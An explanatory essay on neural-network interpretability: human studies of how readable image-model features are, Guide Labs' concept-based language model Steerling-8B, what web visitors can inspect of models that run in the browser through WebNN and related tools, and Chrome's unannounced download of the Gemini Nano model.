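The scores match the human answers from 2023 well. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Across the nine models, the correlation was 0.98. Across single units it was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in the human answers. They also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks. For 236 new participants, the easy units were easier than randomly chosen ones and the hard units were harder.

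The researchers then scored all the units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores. The correlation was about −0.5, so accuracy statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models. Most of the variation came from the least readable units. The best units were about equally readable across models, but some models also had a group of units that scored little better than chance.

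One experiment separates the effect of accuracy from that of size. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single network, ResNet-50, and scored how readable its units were after every pass through the training pictures. The average score jumped to around 0.93 after the first pass, then slowly declined as the network became more accurate. The number of weights stayed the same throughout, so the decline wasn't caused by an increase in size.

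Within a network, units in wider layers tended to score higher for interpretability, as one would expect if superposition comes from having too few units. The researchers take this as a hint that adding units to each layer, rather than adding more layers, could make a model easier to interpret. They caution that width may vary along with other properties, such as a layer's depth, and later layers also tended to score higher.

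### Pointing at features and naming them

People can sometimes choose correctly between two photographs without knowing what a unit responds to, by noticing that one of them looks like the weakly activating images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, two of the nine models.

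In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. The order reverses when each model is compared with its new baseline, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own. Gaps of a few points between models in the earlier work, including GoogLeNet's small lead, are therefore unreliable. The automated score may have the same weakness, since it is based on the same task and its designers checked it against the same answers.

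Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants could not answer by eliminating wrong options. They also tested internal features instead of single units, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that separate overlapping features. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. Participants saw pictures of what activates a feature, then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

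All six models are vision transformers. Two learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which share one basic size.

| Model | Training | Locating (chance = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between people | Confidence (1–5) |
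|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A separate model measured how well a description fits the pictures, and another measured how similar different people's descriptions of a feature are.

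All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B on locating, fit and agreement. They are the same size as ViT-B, so the likely cause is how they were trained. Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a comparison of size, and people located the larger model's features better and agreed more about what they were. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but this result doesn't support the idea that larger models have less readable features.

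The best predictor of readability was locality, meaning how small a region of the picture a feature responds to. Across the six models, locality correlated with the locating score at 0.91. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may explain why it did better than DINOv2. However, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar pattern among single units and found no reliable one.

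Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they located least accurately and agreed on least. A developer who asks testers whether a feature makes sense may therefore get a reassuring but wrong answer.

### A language model built around labelled concepts

The picture tests do not transfer directly to text. An early approach for language models was to have one model describe what the units of another respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues credit this approach to Bills and colleagues (2023) and mention that Huang and colleagues (2023) later pointed out possible errors in such descriptions.

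More recently, Guide Labs reported in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that its language models improved on four measures of interpretability as it trained them with more compute, meaning more calculations. This contradicts the expectation that models become harder to understand as they grow. Guide Labs had changed how it trained the models because ordinary training does not require a readable internal structure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the changes in detail.

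To label the training text, Guide Labs first had an existing language model tag 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents. One passage, about catching rare Pokémon, received tags for its topic, informative tone and purpose as a guide. The company then grouped and filtered the tags into a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. It trained another model to label the rest of the text with these concepts.

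An ordinary language model turns a text into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and uses it to compute a score for every token it could produce. Guide Labs placed a concept module between these two steps. The module rebuilds the hidden state as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ comes from the known concepts in the library, and û comes from about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model develops during training without labels. The residual, ε, is what neither set of concepts accounts for.

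Each concept has its own direction in the hidden state, and the module adds more of that direction when it detects the concept more strongly. The last step is a weighted sum, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions. Suppose the token "ballot" scores 5.0, with 3.0 from known concepts, 1.4 from discovered ones and 0.6 from the residual. The 3.0 might split further into 2.2 from a concept for elections and 0.8 from one for formal writing. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one token.

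The discovered concepts need names before people can use them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes naming each concept by looking at the tokens it favours most. If these are all British spellings, for instance, the concept is named after them. This works only if the tokens have a recognisable theme.

During training, the model has to do four things at once: predict the text, detect the known concepts, rebuild the hidden state, and keep the known and discovered parts from carrying the same information. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. The training program therefore combines the module's estimates for the tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

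P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the estimates for two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The program then compares P with the label and adjusts the weights. Early in training, when the module's estimates are poor, the program often replaces them with the correct labels, and does so less often as training goes on.

### How the four measures changed with scale

Guide Labs measured the following:

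- Detection error: how wrong the module is about which known concepts occur in new passages.
- Overlap: how much information the known and discovered parts share.
- Concept contribution: how much of a token's score comes from concepts rather than the residual. In the "ballot" example it is 4.4 out of 5.0, or 88%.
- Label alignment: how well the tokens that a known concept favours match its label, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another language model gives the rating.

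The company trained two families of models with the module. One writes a token at a time, and the other fills in hidden tokens within a block. The training compute varied about a thousandfold, and in both families all four measures improved as it increased. Guide Labs fitted a curve to each measure:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

C is the training compute, e is the value that the measure approaches, and β determines how fast it gets there. For overlap in the second family, β is 0.217 and e is zero, so ten times the compute reduces the overlap by about 39% (10^(−0.217) ≈ 0.61).

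These curves account for only 49% to 75% of the variation between models. A second formula, with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training text, accounts for 62% to 94%. In this formula, detection and separation improve mainly with more parameters, and label alignment improves mainly with more text. No single split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and text is best for all four measures.

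Guide Labs then used both formulas, based only on the small models, to forecast the results for Steerling-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
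| Label alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the measures were fairly close to both forecasts. Guide Labs says that the fourth, overlap, was better than predicted, but this is true only of the forecast from compute. The second formula, which fits the small models better, forecast less than half the measured overlap.

Steerling-8B also developed a problem during training that the small models had not shown. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, overlap stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the last third and peaked at around 2.7. The company attributes this rise to two schedules that became harsher at the same time, one hiding more of the text from the model and the other replacing fewer of its concept estimates with correct labels. Label alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then fell,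 even though more text was supposed to improve it.

Guide Labs reduced the overlap by adding a training stage with a gentler schedule and a revised penalty. The table shows Steerling-8B after this stage, so its figures partly reflect the fix and do not cleanly test the effect of scaling up the same recipe.

The fixed library also makes the trend harder to interpret. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size, 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The library is far too big for the smallest models, and Guide Labs acknowledges that this worsens their text predictions. Some of the improvement in interpretability with size may come from this mismatch shrinking as the models grow.

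Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room for them. This fits the account of superposition, but it assumes that the number of concepts stays the same while the hidden state grows. Ordinary training doesn't fix the number of features, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues it grew in step with the number of dimensions. The Guide Labs result is therefore good evidence that models don't have to become harder to understand as they grow, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models become easier to understand.

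### What the concept scores leave unexplained

Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand all of Steerling-8B. The exact sum covers only the last step. People can use it to see that a concept for elections raised the score for "ballot", but the layers that set how strongly the concept was activated are still transformer layers.

Concept contribution also counts known and discovered concepts together, so Steerling-8B's figure of 0.876 does not measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts that had a human-readable label from the start.

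Even an exact contribution can have a misleading label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would correctly show how much the concept affected the output, but a reader would wrongly conclude that only sports mattered. Replacing the model's estimates with correct labels during training is meant to discourage concepts from carrying hidden information. Guide Labs also ran a study with people to check whether the names in its library make sense, but a trained concept with a sensible name can still contain other information.

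In a forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter raised a related concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this, because the concepts' contributions are added together to produce the score. The concern is more serious for the labels, because the model could learn to match them while using the same concepts to carry other information.

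Researchers can test whether a concept's label is accurate by strengthening the concept and checking whether the text changes accordingly. After the main training run, strengthening concepts worked on average but made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never activated, however much they were strengthened, and the researchers associate this failure with rarer concepts. Results improved after they trained the model to respond to such changes.

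All these findings come from the company that designed the recipe and chose the measures. The measures also apply only to models with a concept module, so they cannot show whether Steerling-8B is easier to understand than an ordinary model of the same size.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

If accurate models have to be hard to read, a developer who wants a transparent web page must accept worse results. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that modern image models trade interpretability for accuracy, and the correlation of −0.5 across 835 models seems to support this claim. Colin and colleagues deny this trade-off, because they found no significant correlation between readability and performance on any of three tasks.

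The two results are more similar than they seem. Colin and colleagues found correlations between −0.48 and −0.60 for classifying photographs, much like the one in the large survey. The correlations were between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing a picture into labelled regions, and near zero only for telling objects apart. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant by the usual standard, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

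However, a correlation among existing models doesn't prove that accuracy requires unreadable features. Developers designed most of these models to predict better, and hardly anyone tried to make the units readable. DINOv3 is better evidence because it is among the most capable of the six models, yet people located its features almost as well as those of the best foundation model on that test. Colin and colleagues still want direct experiments on whether training for local features reduces capability.

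The answer also depends on the task. The fields of an order form, such as the price and the delivery country, already mean something to people. An additive model can combine them in a way a person can check, and it may lose little accuracy. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, since it can show a shoulder in one frame and a bookcase in the next. An image model has to combine many pixels to form a feature that a person could name.

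Guide Labs compared its language model Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the others averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The company concludes that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. But the models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the concept module's effect on performance. Guide Labs' smaller models are a fairer test because the company trained them both with and without the module. In these models, the module made only a small difference to how quickly prediction errors fell as compute increased.

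That small loss of capability applies to a model that can still use the residual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also describes a comparison in which Guide Labs removed the residual. Every prediction then had to pass through the concepts, so concept contribution was 100% by definition. The model lost so much capability that the company put the residual back.

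## What can be inspected when a web page supplies the model?

When a web page supplies its own model, visitors receive everything that runs, but some of it is much easier to read than the rest. The blur model on the video-call page is a useful example to follow from download to output.

### The download

A browser's developer tools list every file a page requests, with its address, size and the script that requested it. Suppose the list for the video-call page includes an 8-megabyte file called blur.onnx. The file holds about 2 million weights if each takes up 32 bits, or about 8 million if each takes up 8 bits. The tools can't display the contents in any useful form, but the visitor can save the file.

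The address can reveal more than the size. In its risk register, W3C assumes that smaller sites will prefer other people's models because training is expensive. Many such models come from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection, and an address there leads to whatever documentation the developer published. If the site hosts its own copy, the visitor can compute the file's hash, a short code derived from all its bytes, and compare it with the hashes of public models. A match means the files are almost certainly identical, so published tests of the public model also apply to the site's copy.

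A saved model file shows only what one visitor received at one time. W3C's *Web Neural Network API* (2026), the current draft of the WebNN specification, describes an application that keeps its model in two files and replaces one of them whenever the developer retrains that part. In another example, a page loads a tiny model on devices that can only use their main processor, so an auditor with a fast laptop might never see the model that people with cheap phones get.

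### The script around the model

The page's script shrinks each camera frame, scales the colour values and passes them to the model. The model returns a score for each pixel, and the script blurs every pixel that scores below 0.5. A visitor can pause the script at any line to inspect the model's inputs and the scores it returns. They can also lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 and see more of the room stay sharp.

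Some of the most important questions about the page concern its script rather than its weights. W3C's list of uses for WebNN includes a call page that detects whether the user is at her desk and notifies the other participants when she returns. The video-call page could do this without another model, because the chair is probably empty if almost every pixel scores below 0.5. A few lines of script could log her absences and send them to an employer. A reader who knows JavaScript could find those lines without understanding the weights.

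*Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2025), from the engineers adding WebNN to Chrome, states that most developers do not program the execution of their models by hand. They use libraries such as ONNX Runtime Web, LiteRT.js or Transformers.js, so the page's own fifty lines take patience to find and may sit among many thousands of lines of library code.

### The model file

Two common formats for page-supplied models are ONNX, which Microsoft and Facebook introduced in 2017 for moving models between programs, and TensorFlow Lite, a Google format for phones and other small devices. Files in both formats contain a graph and weights. The graph lists the model's operations and shows which results feed into which later operations. One entry in the blur model might be a convolution that slides 16 small filters across the picture, each covering three by three pixels in three colours. The entry gives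 the names of its input and of the array that holds its 432 weights.

Both formats are binary, so a text editor shows mostly gibberish. Netron, a free viewer that runs in a browser, draws the graph as boxes and arrows. Clicking a box shows its settings, input and output sizes, and weights.

A reader can be certain of some things from the drawing, whatever the weights are. If the camera frame is the only input, the model cannot use the caller's name or the previous frame. If the only output is one score per pixel, the model does not return a separate estimate of the caller's age or mood.

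Netron's drawing of a model can't show whether the model treats a headset as part of the person, or whether it fails more often on dark skin. Both depend on the weights, which Netron shows as arrays of numbers such as 0.0871 and −0.2240, so two models with identical drawings can differ on both.

Google released another viewer, Model Explorer, in 2024 for graphs too large to take in as one drawing. It groups the operations into layers that the reader opens one at a time, and it can show two graphs side by side, for example before and after a conversion. Model2WebNN translates a model file into WebNN code, so a web developer can read the structure in JavaScript. These tools make the graph easier to navigate, but they don't make the weights easier to understand.

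### What runs on the device

A page can run its model through several interfaces. WebAssembly is a binary format for fast code that runs on the main processor. Developer tools can show this code as text and pause it, but it is usually the library's general code for multiplying and adding arrays, and it would be the same for a model that did a different task. WebGPU runs small programs on the graphics chip. The page gives the browser these programs as text, so a reader can find them too, but they also describe the arithmetic only in general.

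WebNN is different because the script describes the neural network itself to the browser, one operation at a time. The specification defines fewer than a hundred kinds of operation, from addition to convolution. An example from W3C computes C = 0.2 × A + B, where A and B each hold four numbers:

1. The script asks the browser for a context, which represents the hardware that will do the work. The script can express a preference, such as low power, but the browser makes the choice.
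2. It creates a graph builder and declares the inputs A and B and the constant 0.2. In a real model, the constants are the weights.
3. It adds a multiplication and an addition. The browser calculates nothing yet and only keeps track of which result goes where.
4. It calls build() and names C as the output. The browser works backwards from C to collect every operation that C depends on, then compiles them, which means converting them into a form that the device's own machine-learning software can run.
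5. It creates tensors, arrays of numbers that the browser manages, for A, B and C. It marks the one for C as readable, fills A with 1.0 and B with 0.8, and starts the calculation with dispatch().
6. It reads C and gets four ones, because 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.

After the fourth step, the script can no longer inspect the graph's operations or weights, because the compiled graph has only one method, destroy(), which frees its memory. A script can read a tensor only if it created that tensor as readable, and it can never read a tensor that holds constants.

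The compiled graph may also differ from the one the script described. The browser can merge the multiplication and the addition into one step to save time, or split a complicated operation into simpler ones, and scripts cannot see the result. According to *WebNN is the future of browsers AI* (2025), browsers convert the graph for software that includes DirectML on Windows and Core ML on Apple devices. The same page can therefore run different compiled graphs on different visitors' machines.

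Despite these restrictions, a visitor can see every operation and weight by pausing the page's script before it calls build(), because the script has to supply them all. A script can also expose almost any intermediate result by listing it as an additional output when it calls build(). In the example, it could output 0.2 × A as well as C. A researcher could edit the video-call page's script in the same way to get the output of the blur model's fifth layer. They would have to do so before compilation, because a compiled graph never changes and each builder can produce only one.

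Some of the secrecy protects users. Websites can recognise returning visitors by combining small details about their devices, such as the hardware that runs a graph, a practice called fingerprinting. According to the minutes of W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026), Mike Wyrzykowski of Apple objected to any mechanism that tells a page which device ran its graph. Rafael Cintron of Microsoft suggested rough figures as a compromise, such as "90% run on NPU" (an NPU is a chip designed for neural networks). Wyrzykowski's objection concerns what a website learns, so a panel in the developer tools could in principle show the person at the computer which device ran the graph without telling the page.

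### What browsers' own tools show

The W3C register lists the lack of support in browser developer tools as risk TE-R1. According to W3C, web developers know how to inspect HTML, CSS and JavaScript but need specialised tools for neural networks, which makes it harder for them to get started. W3C's suggested mitigation is for browser makers to extend the view-source custom to neural networks by adding developer tool features that give people an intuitive sense of what a network does.

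WebNN would make such features easier to build because the browser receives each operation by name. When a model runs through WebAssembly, the browser receives general-purpose code and has no simple way to identify it as a neural network. Developers can also label each WebNN operation, for example "mul#1234", and the label may appear in error messages. Labels are empty by default, and they identify an operation without showing what it contributes.

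Chrome's developer tools had no such feature in December 2025. Chromestatus lists only ordinary JavaScript debugging for WebNN. The engineers had considered a tool that exports a site's graph to open in other programs, but it existed only as an internal extension and a set of start-up options. At that time, Mozilla was still planning to implement WebNN in Firefox, and Apple had not said publicly whether it would do so in Safari.

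The start-up options work for people willing to use a command line. *WebNN Flags in Chromium based Browsers* describes one that saves the graph as a TensorFlow Lite file and another that saves the optimised graph as an ONNX file. The ONNX file shows some of the changes the browser made to the graph, which a page's script cannot find out. But Chrome runs the model inside a sandbox, a barrier that keeps web content away from the rest of the computer, and the sandbox can stop Chrome from saving the file. The documented commands turn the sandbox off, which is reasonable on a test machine but dangerous for everyday browsing.

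Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 149)* announces an experimental panel for inspecting the functions that a page offers to visiting AI agents. *WebAI Extension*, an add-on, monitors models supplied by the browser. Neither of these more recent developer tool features is meant to draw the graph of a model supplied by the page.

W3C lists Netron in its register as a mitigation for TE-R2, the risk about complexity, and describes it and a second tool, WebSHAP, as using "model-agnostic explainability techniques". That description fits WebSHAP, which explains single outputs, but not Netron, which only draws what is in the model file. Netron is a good mitigation for TE-R1 because it gives developers a way to open a model. It does little about TE-R2 because drawing a network doesn't make its parts any less entangled.

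### Comparison with minified code and WebAssembly

Web developers already have ways to deal with two kinds of code that are hard to read. The first is minified JavaScript, in which names are shortened. Developers can publish it with a source map, a file that links each position in the minified code to a position in the original. For example, when someone pauses the program at "a", the developer tools can show line 18 of cart.js, where the programmer wrote "shippingCost".

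The second is WebAssembly. Browsers receive it as binary code, but developer tools can convert any WebAssembly file into a text format defined by the standard. In this format, for example, an addition appears as "i32.add". The text is tedious to read and usually lacks the names the programmer gave to functions and variables, but it is complete, and a patient expert can work out what a function does.

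A similar format for neural networks is under discussion. The minutes of the March 2026 meeting describe a proposal for a human-readable file type, .webnn, which would store the graph as text and the weights in a separate binary file. According to W3C, the intended benefits include code review within teams and long-term reproducibility. The group invited more feedback and made no decision. If browsers adopted the format, a visitor could read the structure of a page's model as easily as a WebAssembly function, and probably more easily, since one "conv2d" operation represents much more computation than one "i32.add".

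People would still be unable to interpret the weights. The weights are binary, but a program can print them as numbers. At 500 to a page, the blur model's 2 million weights would fill 4,000 pages, and someone who read them all would not know how the model treats headsets.

A source map wouldn't help either, because nobody wrote a clearer version of the weights for it to point to. The closest thing to a source is the training program together with the training pictures. But a line in a minified file corresponds to a particular line in the original, whereas thousands of pictures may each have changed the same weight slightly. Publishing both the program and the pictures would show people how the model was made and let those with enough computing power train it again, but they wouldn't be able to read the new weights either.

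Minification and compilation remove an explanation that a developer can choose to restore, but a developer who trained a network has no such explanation to publish. This is the clearest difference between opacity that comes from withholding information and opacity that comes from the model itself.

### An image classifier and a language model

A drawing of a model's graph is also a poor guide to how hard the model is to understand. MobileNetV2 is a small image classifier that Google designed for phones. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model whose smallest version fits in a browser, and W3C lists it among the models that WebNN should be able to run.

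| | MobileNetV2 | GPT-2, smallest version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one picture of 224 × 224 pixels | up to 1,024 tokens |
| Output | 1,000 scores, one per category | 50,257 scores, one per possible next token |
| Structure | mostly convolutions, 52 in all | 12 blocks with the same structure |
| Operations | about 100 | roughly 200 |
| Weights | 3.5 million | 124 million |
| Size at 32 bits per weight | 14 MB | 498 MB |

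GPT-2 has about 35 times as many weights as MobileNetV2 but only about twice as many operations. These operation counts exclude steps that only rearrange numbers, and they would be higher for files from some conversion tools, which split the operations more finely. GPT-2's diagram is arguably simpler than MobileNetV2's, because its twelve blocks all have the same structure. But a single box in it, the first matrix multiplication in a block's feed-forward layers, holds 2.4 million weights, two-thirds as many as all of MobileNetV2.

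MobileNetV2's graph shows that the model reduces the picture in stages to 1,280 numbers, which the last layer turns into 1,000 scores. The script usually contains the list of category names. Together, the graph and the list show every answer the model can give. If "wheelchair" is not on the list, the model will never report one, even when the photograph is clear.

GPT-2's graph sets no such limit. The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and choosing one token after another can produce almost any text. If someone trained it further to write recipes or insults, the weights would change but the graph would stay the same. A reader can learn from the graph that the model writes text, but almost nothing about what kind.

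The script partly makes up for this. A WebNN graph computes the scores for the next token and then stops, so the loop that picks a token and runs the model again has to be in the page's code. A reader can check that code to see whether the page always picks the highest-scoring token or chooses partly at random. With newer models that follow instructions, the script often contains the instructions too. If a shop instructs its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand first, a visitor can read that in plain English, but can't tell from the script how reliably the model follows the instruction.

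### Teaching tools

Unlike structure viewers, some educational websites show a model as it runs. Transformer Explainer, which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in 2024, runs the smallest version of GPT-2 in the visitor's browser. The visitor types the start of a sentence and sees how the tokens pass through the model's blocks, the attention weights between each token and the earlier ones, and which next tokens get the highest probabilities. CNN Explainer, an earlier tool from the same university, does something similar for a small image classifier with ten categories.

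These websites are a good remedy for Burrell's second cause of opacity, the lack of technical skill. A web developer who has spent half an hour with Transformer Explainer will recognise the repeated blocks in Netron's drawing of another language model. But each website is built around the model its makers chose, so visitors learn how this kind of network works in general, not why a chatbot on another page gave a wrong answer. Even for GPT-2, Transformer Explainer shows that one token had an attention weight of 40% on another, but not what information passed between them.

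### How many sites supply their own model

Nobody seems to have published a count of the websites that run their own models in the browser. HTTP Archive, which regularly crawls millions of sites, has the nearest figures in *Generative AI*, part of its annual report, but they count the use of interfaces.

| Interface | Measure in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Chrome page loads, December | 5.64% |
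| WebGPU | desktop sites, July | 0.243% |
| WebNN | Chrome page loads, highest value of the year | 0.000029% |

WebAssembly use had risen from 3.37% of page loads in January 2024, and WebGPU use from 0.035% of desktop sites in July 2024. HTTP Archive warns that using either technology doesn't prove that a site uses AI, because games, 3D graphics and other heavy calculations also use them. The figures aren't an upper limit on AI use either, since models can also run through WebGL, an older graphics interface.

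Only WebNN is specific to neural networks, and its highest recorded use was about 3 page loads in 10 million. At that time, users had to switch it on themselves. Chrome's engineers planned a public trial on real websites, but Grant (2026), one of those engineers, announced another delay early in the year because problems had to be fixed first. Microsoft's *WebNN [Closed]*, the page for the matching trial in Edge, lists an expiry date of 11 August 2026 and no longer accepts registrations.

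Between January and November 2025, developer downloads rose by 185% for ONNX Runtime's web version and by 70% for TensorFlow.js, a similar library from Google. This suggests growing interest, but one developer can download a library many times, and a single popular site can serve it to millions of people.

Searching code for signs of a model is unreliable. HTTP Archive's crawl found apparent calls to a browser interface for writing text on about 0.13% of sites. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that many of these came from an unrelated library that used the same name, so they left the figure out of their charts. A visitor can establish with some effort whether a particular page runs a model, but doing so for the whole web is much harder.

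### The interest in keeping models secret

Companies that spend a lot of money training a model may not want visitors to save it. This concern came up in 2022, when the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, considered the proposed Model Loader API. The API would have let a page give the browser a complete model file to run, whereas WebNN requires a script to supply the graph and weights piece by piece.

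W3C's *Web Machine Learning Model Loader API* (2022) records that review. One reviewer asked how the interface would stop a model from leaking out of the browser, since some companies regard their models as intellectual property. The proposal mentioned a "DRM-like solution". DRM, or digital rights management, lets people watch a film in their browser but not copy it. Several reviewers disliked the idea because DRM had already brought black boxes into the web's security model and they didn't want more.

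A supporter of protection replied that many models are expensive to train, and that companies would not put their best ones on the web without it. He thought the Model Loader API was probably the only interface that could protect models, and that this could be its most attractive feature. Presumably, the browser could decrypt an encrypted file out of the script's reach. A site that uses WebNN can also encrypt its file, but its script must decrypt the weights before passing them on, and a visitor can pause the script at that point.

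Another participant, who also opposed DRM, argued that protecting a model would be less harmful than protecting a film. DRM for films makes the browser run secret code, which could be malicious, whereas a protected model would mostly consist of numbers for known operations such as multiplication. This is a fairly convincing argument about security, but protection would still hide those numbers from an auditor, who needs them to examine a layer or check whether the model is identical to a published one. The same participant acknowledged in passing that protection might obstruct interpretability, and added that W3C probably lacked the expertise to discuss it.

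The proposers agreed to leave DRM for later and concentrate on open formats. When the reviewers returned to the question in October, one pointed out that no existing hardware could provide such protection. The reviewers closed the review as satisfied, and some wanted it on record that they did not endorse DRM for models.

Legal risks can discourage people from inspecting a model even when they are technically able to. W3C notes in its register that the debate about DRM for video was largely about whether the law would protect security researchers who took such systems apart. It expects people who examine models for bias may face a similar problem. An auditor who can easily save blur.onnx may still need legal advice on whether the site's terms allow them to analyse it.

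The lack of protection also affects which models reach the browser. HTTP Archive observes that weights cannot stay secret once users have downloaded them, so sites mostly run open-weight models, which are typically less powerful than closed ones. A company that wants to keep its weights secret today can leave the model on its own server. Protecting downloaded weights might bring better models onto people's devices, where camera pictures could stay private, but visitors would lose the ability to examine those models.

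## What can be inspected when the browser or a server supplies the model?

Google gives people the weights of one of its own models, Gemini Nano, through Chrome rather than a web page. This small language model helps people write text in web forms and helps Chrome recognise scams. Its weights are in an ordinary file that users can copy, though some were surprised in 2026 to find the file on their computers.

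### A file that arrived without notice

Privacy researcher Alexander Hanff documented one installation in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April 2026 he created a new Chrome profile, the folder where Chrome keeps one user's settings and data, for an automated check of 100 websites. A program opened the pages and waited five minutes on each, with no human keyboard or mouse input. By 29 April the profile contained a 4 GB model.

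Apple's macOS logs changes to files, and Chrome cannot edit that log. It shows the following for the afternoon of 24 April:

- 16:38:54: Chrome creates a folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel.
- 16:47:22: Chrome unpacks a file called weights.bin, at the same time as a security update.
- 16:53:22: Chrome moves weights.bin into the new folder.

The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's own settings file contained the same model version as the log, 2025.8.8.1141, and an active setting named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload.

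Google's developer guide *The Prompt API* (2025) says the download starts when a website first uses the API. MDN's reference page *Prompt API* says the API requires the visitor to have interacted with the page recently, so a website probably did not trigger Hanff's download. The background setting is a more likely cause.

In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, a reporter found the 4GB file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's own laptop shortly after a Chrome update. When the reporter deleted it from the first Mac, it came back within minutes.

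Google replied that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024, that the model works without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. Since February 2026, the company had also been rolling out a setting to turn off and remove the model, under "System" in Chrome's ordinary settings. Engadget pointed out that Hanff had missed this setting when he wrote that only hidden options, company policies or uninstalling Chrome would stop the file from returning.

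By early August, Google had expanded its help page. Mehrotra (2026), in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation*, and Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, report that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space before it downloads the models. Kerns adds that the installed models still use only about 4 GB. Google also warns on the page that deleting the files does not prevent another download, whereas the setting does.

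Users still get vaguer information than developers. The help page lists "sufficient device performance" as a requirement, while Google's developer guide specifies either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or at least 16 GB of RAM and four processor cores.

### Notice is a separate problem from complexity

Hanff wants Chrome to ask before it downloads the model, or to wait until someone first uses a feature that needs it. He also wants Google to list the models in the settings, describe them before people install Chrome, leave a deleted model deleted, and inform everyone who already has the file. Google could make these changes without anyone understanding the model's weights.

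Two weeks earlier, Hanff had made much the same complaints about Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, which had written a settings file of about 350 bytes for each of seven browsers. A programmer can read such a file in a minute, but users still received no notice of it.

Some of the complaints do depend on the model's size. Hanff estimates that sending 4 GB to one device uses 0.24 kWh and causes 0.06 kg of CO₂-equivalent emissions. For 500 million devices, the emissions would total 30,000 tonnes. He chose 500 million as an illustration because Google does not publish the number of devices.

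Hanff also considers the download illegal in Europe. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Chrome works without the file, so he sees a direct breach. This is his professional opinion, not a ruling. Google could presumably answer that scam detection is part of the browser people requested.

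Scam detection also complicates his proposal to download the model on first use. A user who clicks "Help me write" has asked for the feature, but scam detection has to be running before the user knows there is a danger. Chrome would therefore have to request permission in advance or show a notice that the user can act on later.

### What a user can learn from the file

A user who finds weights.bin can see its size and when it arrived, and its folder's name gives the model version. The page chrome://on-device-internals also shows the model's current size. Two users can compare hashes of their files to check whether Chrome gave them the same model. But they cannot match the file with a public copy, as they might with the blur model, because Google has not released Gemini Nano as an open model.

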